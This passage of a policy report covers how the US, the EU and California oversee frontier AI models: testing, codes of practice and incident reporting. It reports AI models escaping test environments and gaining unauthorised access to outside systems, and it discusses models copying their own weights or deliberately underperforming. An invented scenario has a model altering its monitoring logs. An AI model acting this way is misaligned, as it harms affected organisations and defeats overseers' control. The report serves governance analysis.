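In early August, five Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand complained to the administration about its "ad hoc, case-by-case regulation" of frontier models. They asked how officials decide that a model threatens national security, which agencies are responsible, whether independent experts take part and how a developer can appeal. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They warned that unpredictable restrictions could drive customers to Chinese models.

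### When review becomes approval

The senators were reacting largely to events that began ten days after Trump signed the order. On 12 June, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office, reports that the directive took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

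The department cited an undisclosed security concern, later described as a narrow jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards). After private negotiations, selected partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

The order's ban on licensing did not prevent this, because the ban limits only what officials may do under that part of the order, and the Commerce Department acted under a separate power, export controls. The government also has gentler ways to influence developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, expect that companies refusing the voluntary review may be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts or trusted partner status.

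A US developer needs no permit to release a model, but it has a strong reason to satisfy officials first. The reviews are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often companies delay a launch to do so. This arrangement could be worse for a developer than a licensing system. A licensing law would normally set out criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal, whereas Anthropic had to disable two of its products within hours and negotiate without any published standard.

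The episode shows that the government can act quickly when it considers a hosted model dangerous, but similar action would have achieved little against Kimi K3 once people had downloaded its weights.

### OpenAI's proposal for compulsory tests

On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI asked for stricter rules than the order's. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal law that would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release. The table compares this proposal with the order.

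| | Executive Order 14409 | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Compulsory for the most capable models |
| Subject of the tests | Hacking ability | Dangerous capabilities, safeguards and the remaining risk |
| Leading agency | NSA decides which models are covered | CAISI evaluates the models |
| Time limit | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | A deadline in the law; if CAISI misses it, the developer may release |
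| Publication | Officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate" | The developer publishes the findings and its response |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

OpenAI would introduce the requirement only once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. It also wants Congress to make the centre permanent, fund it properly and let it hire quickly at competitive pay. Outside assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine powerful models in internal use, including in the months before release. Federal agencies could use a frontier model only if it had gone through a recognised evaluation. In return, the federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

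The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that both genuine concern and self-interest may lie behind the proposal for compulsory reviews. Large companies can afford such reviews more easily than small ones, and the rules could keep cheaper Chinese models out of the US market. But the proposal would also force OpenAI to publish unfavourable findings about its own models, which the order does not require.

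Two weeks later, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, published a detailed critique with the same title as OpenAI's document, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). Khan asks what the government would need to make the plan work and objects mainly to the order of the steps. Congress can override state laws immediately, but evaluators have no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or AI systems' ability to speed up AI development. If the state laws ended first, the country could spend years without working state rules or a working federal system.

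Khan also argues that the evaluation is closer to advisory than mandatory. If CAISI found that a model could help people make a biological weapon, the developer could publish the finding, explain why it disagreed and release the model anyway. Public criticism and lawsuits might discourage such a release, but they could not reverse the harm if a catastrophe occurred.

The deadline rule makes this worse, because a model could go on sale without an evaluation when CAISI had too much work. Khan's suggestion of a limited extension instead of automatic permission would be a sensible compromise. CAISI could extend the deadline once, by perhaps 30 days, if its early results were alarming. The developer would still know the latest possible release date, and a shortage of staff alone would not delay a harmless model.

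Khan does see an advantage in leaving release decisions to developers, because no single government censor could then block a release. Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic took the opposite position, proposing a system modelled on aviation safety in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed their tests. The choice between these approaches depends partly on how reliable the tests are. Evaluators can already demonstrate dangerous hacking abilities directly, but in biology the gap between written tests and laboratory results makes it much easier to block a harmless model by mistake.

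### Staff and independence

CAISI is small for the tasks that either plan would give it. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its UK counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Khan estimates that a draft bill in the House of Representatives implies about $100 million. Khan expects computing to cost comparatively little, since running a model takes far less of it than training one. Skilled people are harder to get because AI companies pay them more than the government does.

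Many of the best candidates for government testing jobs have worked at the companies whose models they would test, which creates conflicts of interest. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as CAISI's director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

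CAISI's independence is also in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The risk of interference is greater if the centre's findings remain secret.

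The administration has given testing a larger role while weakening some of the bodies that do it. The agencies that set up the classified tests have staffing problems too. One of them, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, has lost a third of its staff under Trump, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

The government could afford a compulsory system that covered only a few companies. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, few enough for the government to assess directly without first creating a market of certified private assessors. Even ten times CAISI's current budget would be small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to build a single leading system.

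### Time and access

Thirty days are enough for useful hacking tests. The two institutes completed their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 in less than two weeks. Ten attempts at The Last Ones require at most a billion tokens, and evaluators can run them at the same time. Trials with people take much longer. Hong and colleagues ran theirs from June to August 2025 and published the results the following February, when newer models had replaced the ones tested. A government that wants such evidence has to repeat the trials regularly instead of waiting for each release.

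Model updates create more work for evaluators. The newer version of Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower a month after Anthropic announced the model, so an assessment of the first version would already have been misleading. Evaluators could run a short set of tests on every important update and save the full set for models whose scores rise sharply. OpenAI's proposal calls for thresholds to decide when a new version needs another evaluation, but does not specify them.

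Access is easier to arrange for hosted models than for open-weight ones. Five leading US companies have agreements with CAISI, but each can decide what to share. The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary system could leave gaps if the least willing companies refuse to join. Evaluators may have to wait until Chinese developers release their models before testing them. By then, evaluators can warn possible victims but cannot influence the release.

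Testers also need secure facilities, because a model that is good at hacking may attack systems outside the test. A government institute that tests such models on poorly isolated computers could cause the kind of accident it is trying to prevent. OpenAI's models attacked outside systems in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. In a letter to the commerce secretary about CAISI, Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) cites reports that Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment in August, during a third party's tests.

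### Secrecy

There are good reasons to keep some hacking tests secret, since publishing the exact tasks would help criminals judge and improve their own tools and let developers train a model to pass them. These reasons don't apply to the rules of the procedure. The White House could publish who decides, how long a decision takes, which kinds of ability count and how a developer can appeal without revealing the tasks.

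AISI published Mythos's success rates, the number of attempts and the limits of the test without providing instructions for an attack. In the United States, officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its reports on models while the government put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause did not cover everything, since the joint assessment of Kimi K3 still appeared in July. But customers of American companies lost an independent source of information while the government was expanding its access to unreleased models.

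## Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI

On 10 July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act lets the Commission demand documents and access to a model, fine its developer and order the model's withdrawal from the European market, while the British and American testing institutes rely on developers' cooperation.

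### Two levels of duties

The Act calls a model general-purpose if it can perform many different tasks, and calls the company that puts it on the market its provider. Articles 51 to 55 set duties at two levels. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists three duties for all providers: to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

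Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. Such a risk, as defined in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, comes specifically from the capabilities of the most powerful models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on them. The Act presumes this risk in any model above its computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but a provider can argue to the Commission that its model is an exception, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*.

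Internal use can also bring a model under these rules. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider places a model on the market by building it into its own product or service. Models that serve only minor internal purposes are exempt, unless they pose systemic risk. It is less clear whether the rules apply if a developer uses such a high-risk model only on its own computers in California.

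The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers, and the safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. A company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties, but under Article 55 it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

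### From risk assessment to release

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces that chapter, with a statement from the independent experts who led the drafting. A developer starts by writing a safety framework, much like those Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. The developer must approve the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

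The developer then identifies the risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how each could lead to harm. OpenAI, which signed the code, must therefore consider manipulation even though it had earlier removed persuasion from the severe risks in its own Preparedness Framework.

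Next, the developer decides how much risk it will accept. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable levels based on what a model can do, including at least one level that its model has not reached. Anthropic's two weapons thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, are examples. The developer must explain which safeguards would make the risk acceptable at each level, and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

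The developer runs evaluations to find out which level the model has reached. Testers must try to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the scenarios could, for instance by retraining it or giving it extra tools. They must also guard against the model deliberately doing badly on a test. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The developer then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and can express the result in words such as "moderate" instead of numbers.

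If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It can filter harmful requests, train the model to refuse them, or give access only to vetted users at first. The developer's security must withstand attackers including a criminal group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must also guard against employees and the model itself, which might try to copy its own weights. These security requirements do not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

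The developer puts all this in a model report, which it must give to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what would change that conclusion. It includes the test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge the results independently. The developer normally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models. It has to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

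Independent outside evaluators must also test the model before release, unless it is no riskier than one that has already been through the process or the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. After release, the developer must give a suitable number of evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

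The developer never needs the AI Office's approval. It can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report and the office believes it is acting in good faith. This avoids the queues of a licensing system, and it is a reasonable compromise for a hosted model because the Commission can still order changes. But officials might not read the full report on an open-weight model until three weeks after the weights became public, when a recall could no longer work.

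### Deadlines for reporting incidents

A developer must send the AI Office an initial report after learning that its model was involved in a serious incident, and how soon it must do so depends on the harm.

| Harm that the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying its own weights | 5 days |
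| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or violation of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The same deadlines apply if the developer reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. Suppose a model breaks into another company's network on 1 June and its developer discovers this on 10 June. The initial report is due by 15 June and a progress report by 13 July. If the developer resolves the incident on 1 August, it has until 30 September to send a final report analysing the cause.

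The categories leave gaps. An attack that shuts down a power grid for a week but does no lasting damage may not count as "irreversible", so the two-day deadline might not apply. A model that escapes from its test environment but harms nobody counts as a near miss. The developer must consider it in its risk assessment and may have to update the model report, but the code does not set a number of days for telling the AI Office.

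Two cases from 2026 show that the incident-reporting rules are hard to apply. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in July reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on another security incident, "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

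Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI has also filed a serious incident report that the Act may not have required. A developer in doubt has good reason to report, because under the code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission could make the decision easier by publishing examples of incidents that do and don't qualify.

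### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, and Mistral and Aleph Alpha from Europe. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. No leading Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, is on the list.

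The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than developers that prove compliance in other ways. The large developers were also already doing much of the required safety work. Google signed despite its concern that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the code. He argued that it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI supported the safety chapter but called the copyright rules an overreach and said other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation.

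Meta's argument about scope is worth considering, because a voluntary code becomes hard to refuse if the regulator treats it as the normal way to comply. But refusing to sign does not remove the uncertainty, because Meta must still persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate, without an agreed text to cite. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks if its models qualify as posing them. xAI is in the same position on copyright and transparency.

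### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Until then, a company's older models can stay on sale under weaker requirements than its new ones.

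*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists the four main enforcement powers. The AI Office can request documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and demand access to it (Article 92), and order a provider to correct a problem or withdraw the model (Article 93). Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also fine a company just for refusing an information request.

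Shortly before these powers took effect, the Commission adopted procedural rules for its evaluations, including rules on access to models through a software connection, according to the law firm Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026). It has also set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, advises it on testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

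The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The firm had found the earlier supervision "very cooperative". The office now expects companies to have their documents ready and either to have signed the code or to comply in another way.

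Some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but in October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. The Commission asked them about the attack on Hugging Face and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient.

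*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 55 requires providers to address risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use, which suggests that accidents in testing count. But the risks must be "at Union level", and a developer could argue that a model still being tested in the United States is not on the European market. If that argument succeeds, the Act will be weakest before release, when several of the worst known incidents happened.

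By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a fine under these rules. Investigators need facts before they can punish anyone, so the absence of fines is not yet a sign of weakness. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its powers early, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The US government is pushing in the other direction. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

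### What the digital omnibus changed

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" to simplify the EU's technology laws. The part that amends the AI Act, the AI Omnibus, mainly concerns "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants. The rules for these systems were originally due in August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

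The omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content that shows people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

The delay did not change the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that it did not affect Articles 91 to 93. A company that sells a hiring tool therefore got 16 more months, while the developer of the model inside it got none. The difference is defensible because the proposal tied the delay for high-risk systems to whether technical standards were ready, and developers of general-purpose models already had the code to guide them.

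### Cost and delay

Companies have said that the Act's requirements will slow AI in Europe. The code could delay a release if a developer started the work late. A public call for outside evaluators lasting 20 business days, followed by 20 business days of testing, would take eight weeks. At the pace of releases in 2026, a competitor might release an improved model in that time.

A developer can avoid most of this delay by hiring evaluators in advance and testing the model during training. The code does not require outside testing for a new model if it is no more capable than one that has been through the full process and the developer knows of nothing that makes it riskier. Smaller companies can write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help.

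No reliable public figures show what compliance costs. For a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, a few evaluation teams and a report are probably a small expense. The burden would be heavier for a smaller developer just above the computing threshold. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the safety chapter, and they warned that the threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. They asked the Commission to raise or supplement the threshold and to let providers quickly contest the presumption of systemic risk. These changes would address the cost complaint better than weakening the duties for the most advanced models.

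### Vague criteria

The code often asks for "appropriate" measures and leaves the developer to decide which risks are acceptable. Two companies could test equally dangerous models, set different limits and both go ahead. The Commission would then have to show that one company's limit was unreasonable, which is harder than showing that the company broke a fixed rule.

Even the clearer parts of the code need explanation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published more than a year after the code, interprets the part on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It focuses on the measure requiring companies to assign these responsibilities, which it finds most in need of clarification, and provides a detailed checklist. Developers would benefit from similar guidance on acceptable risk.

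Defenders can reply that precise rules would soon be outdated. A list of tests written in July 2025 would have missed many of the hacking skills that models had a year later. The code also defines some of its flexible terms. "Best practice" means the methods that providers of these models accept as the best at the time, and "state of the art" means research and technology beyond that. Safety work therefore has to improve as the field advances. But these definitions also let the industry help set its own standard. If the leading developers all relaxed their practices under competitive pressure, best practice could decline too.

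Vagueness is harder to defend in the decision to withhold a model than in test methods, which change quickly. The AI Office could ask each developer to name in advance a few test results that would make it withhold its model, then compare the answers. The office already receives the unredacted frameworks, so it could do this without a change in the law.

### The AI Office's capacity

In July 2026, the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance, a Commission official told Soares. The safety team would have about two and a half people per provider if 15 providers had to follow the safety chapter, and nearly eight if five did. That is enough staff to read reports and ask good questions, but probably not enough to repeat the tests for every new model.

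The chairs wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 for general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare. The Commission has proposed 38 additional staff for the AI Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all 38 joined the safety unit, it would have only 76 people.

Pay and recruitment may matter as much as the number of posts. The chairs pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute, which approaches experts directly, hires faster and pays technical staff much more than is usual in government. They also wanted a foresight unit to follow the latest research, because the AI Office's staff were too busy with urgent deadlines. This weakness became visible after the attack on Hugging Face, when Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had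 learned of the attack from a company blog post.

A small office can still be effective if it focuses on the few providers with the most capable models, as Touzet recommends, starting with risks such as hacking. Developers also pay for most of the testing and have to document it, so officials can check samples and investigate suspicious results. But officials will learn little about a danger that neither the developer nor its evaluators looked for.

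### Models delayed or withheld in Europe

Europeans have sometimes waited longer than Americans for AI products, but the best-known delays were linked to data protection or competition law. Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard in 2023 after questions from Ireland's data protection regulator. In 2024, Meta withheld its new image-interpreting Llama models from the EU, mainly because of uncertainty over data protection. Apple delayed its AI features there and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. All three decisions came before the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025.

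These cases show that European rules can together delay products. A company unsure about data protection may be less willing to launch if it also has to file a model report. But the cases are weak evidence against the code itself, and no clear example has emerged of a developer withholding a frontier model from Europe because of the safety chapter.

Safety rules are also meant to cause some delays. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public worldwide because of its hacking abilities, and offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. An assessment that counts withheld models as a drawback of regulation should separate those held back by paperwork from those held back because they were dangerous.

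### What the code adds to existing practice

Defenders of the code point out that much of its safety chapter describes what leading developers were already doing under their own frameworks. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI set out in July 2026 how its existing safety, security and transparency work matched the code. It is therefore hard to argue that the code is unworkable for these companies.

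Even if the best companies would have done most of what the code asks anyway, it at least makes some of their habits harder to abandon. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause alone, but as a signatory it may still continue only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it has to explain that judgement to a public authority. A company can revise its framework, but it must send the AI Office the new version with a record of what changed and why.

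Companies that had done less on safety also have more work to do under the code. CSET describes the safety chapter as a minimum standard that may influence expectations worldwide. A developer without a serious safety framework has to write one if it signs, and otherwise has to show that its own approach is adequate. The effect will depend on whether the Commission examines non-signatories such as Meta as closely as signatories, since otherwise refusing to sign would be easier.

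## Incident reporting: California's law and its first test

California was the first US state to require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. That summer, OpenAI models escaped from a test and gained unauthorised access to another company's systems. The state said the event fell below the law's reporting threshold.

### The stricter bill that came first

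State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarises the earlier bill's requirements. Before training, a developer would have had to secure the model, be able to shut it down completely, and take reasonable measures to prevent critical harm. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable such harm, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance.

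These rules amounted to a duty of care. The state could have penalised a developer for careless precautions even if the developer had described them honestly. If a model caused harm, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it for a first offence and 30% for a repeat offence. For a model just above the cost threshold, those maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

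A duty of care prevents a company from satisfying the law by publishing a weak plan and following it. But under the bill, developers would not have known exactly which precautions were reasonable until a regulator or a court decided, and that uncertainty would have been expensive for them.

Critics also objected that the fixed computing threshold would become outdated and miss efficient small models (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The bill would have partly addressed this by letting a new state board update which models it covered. Industry strongly opposed the bill, and eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening in the state debate, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

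In his veto message, Newsom repeated the objection about small models and warned that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored where a model was used and imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

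Newsom's point about small models is a weak argument for leaving the largest ones unregulated, and the law he signed a year later uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. His argument about settings works well for a tool that selects job applicants, because its dangers depend on how an employer uses it. But a model that is good at hacking can do damage from almost any setting with an internet connection, including its developer's own test computers.

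### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and proposed mandatory incident reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for users. On 29 September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which adopted some of the group's recommendations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* says that he presented it as a blueprint for other states.

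The law has two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses. Large ones must also:

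- publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year and justify any important change within 30 days
- publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and state how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months
- give certain employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company, with monthly updates on what it is doing about them.

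SB 53 requires developers to explain how they handle catastrophic risk and bars materially false statements about it, except those made reasonably and in good faith. It sets no standard for how safe a model must be. Developers can remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

The summaries on internal use give the state its only regular information about models before release. They are confidential, and they are due every three months unless the developer proposes another reasonable schedule. Three months is a long gap, because a company may train, test and start using a new model in that time.

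The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable superior if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger or breaking the law's disclosure rules. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed this group, for example by excluding contractors. An engineer outside the safety team who notices a model behaving alarmingly would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which is little help if the behaviour is dangerous but legal, because it protects employees who report violations of the law.

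A violation can cost up to $1 million. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million, and a far smaller share for the biggest companies. Bad publicity or a lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent.

Amendments in the final weeks of the legislative session lowered the penalty from $10 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic supported the bill, while several industry groups opposed it or demanded changes. The amendment that mattered most in the law's first year limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that result in harm.

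### Four kinds of critical safety incident

Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

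An injury to one person is enough for the first and third kinds. The second depends on the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

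A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Under the text of the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the report to OES need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The developer can file an amended report when it learns more.

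### Three invented events

SB 53 does not require a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody has been hurt, even though the thief can run the model without safeguards. The theft becomes reportable if the thief later uses the model in an attack that injures someone, but the report would then come too late to help prevent that injury. The European code, by contrast, gives developers five days to report the theft itself.

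In the second event, a frontier model controls the robots in a warehouse. It ignores a command to stop, and a robot breaks a worker's arm. This is a loss of control that causes bodily injury, so a developer that finds out on 3 March must report it to OES by 18 March. If the robots are still moving and could seriously hurt somebody else, the developer must also alert an authority within 24 hours of finding out.

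In the third, engineers discover that a model they use for programming has been altering the logs they use to monitor it. Nobody asked it to, and they were not testing it for deception. The fourth part of the definition does not require an injury, but the behaviour must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the model was hiding an attempt to build hacking tools, the developer should probably report it. If it was hiding that it had skipped some tedious checks, the developer could argue that the risk of a catastrophe was no higher. The developer makes this judgement itself, and a company that wants to avoid attention has a reason to conclude that the risk did not increase.

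### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models left their test environment while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, and gained unauthorised access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

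Pho reports that the state did not consider the Hugging Face incident serious enough to meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The state's view is easy to understand for the first three parts of the definition, since no one had stolen a model's weights, nobody was reported injured, and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

The fourth part is harder to apply. It requires neither injury nor damage, so the outcome depends on whether the models deceived OpenAI and how much their behaviour raised the risk of a catastrophe. The incident happened during a test, but the exception covers only tests designed to provoke deception. A lawyer could argue that it did not apply, because a test of hacking skills invites a model to attack a practice target, not to mislead the people supervising it. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that analysed SB 53, is more cautious than the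 state. Her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) calls it "unclear" whether any incident of the past year, including this one, was reportable.

If the incident was clearly exempt, the law's definition excludes the kind of event legislators most wanted to hear about. If it was a borderline case, developers and officials could not tell what the law required when it happened.

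OpenAI disclosed the incident although California law did not require it to, and Herbosch notes that it also informed the EU's AI Office. This shows that a reputable company may report voluntarily, especially when another company has been affected and could reveal the incident first. It is little evidence of whether developers would report escapes that stay inside their own networks. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, calls voluntary reports insufficient and wants mandatory ones.

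### OpenAI's request and the investigation

On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for possible serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. The company said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

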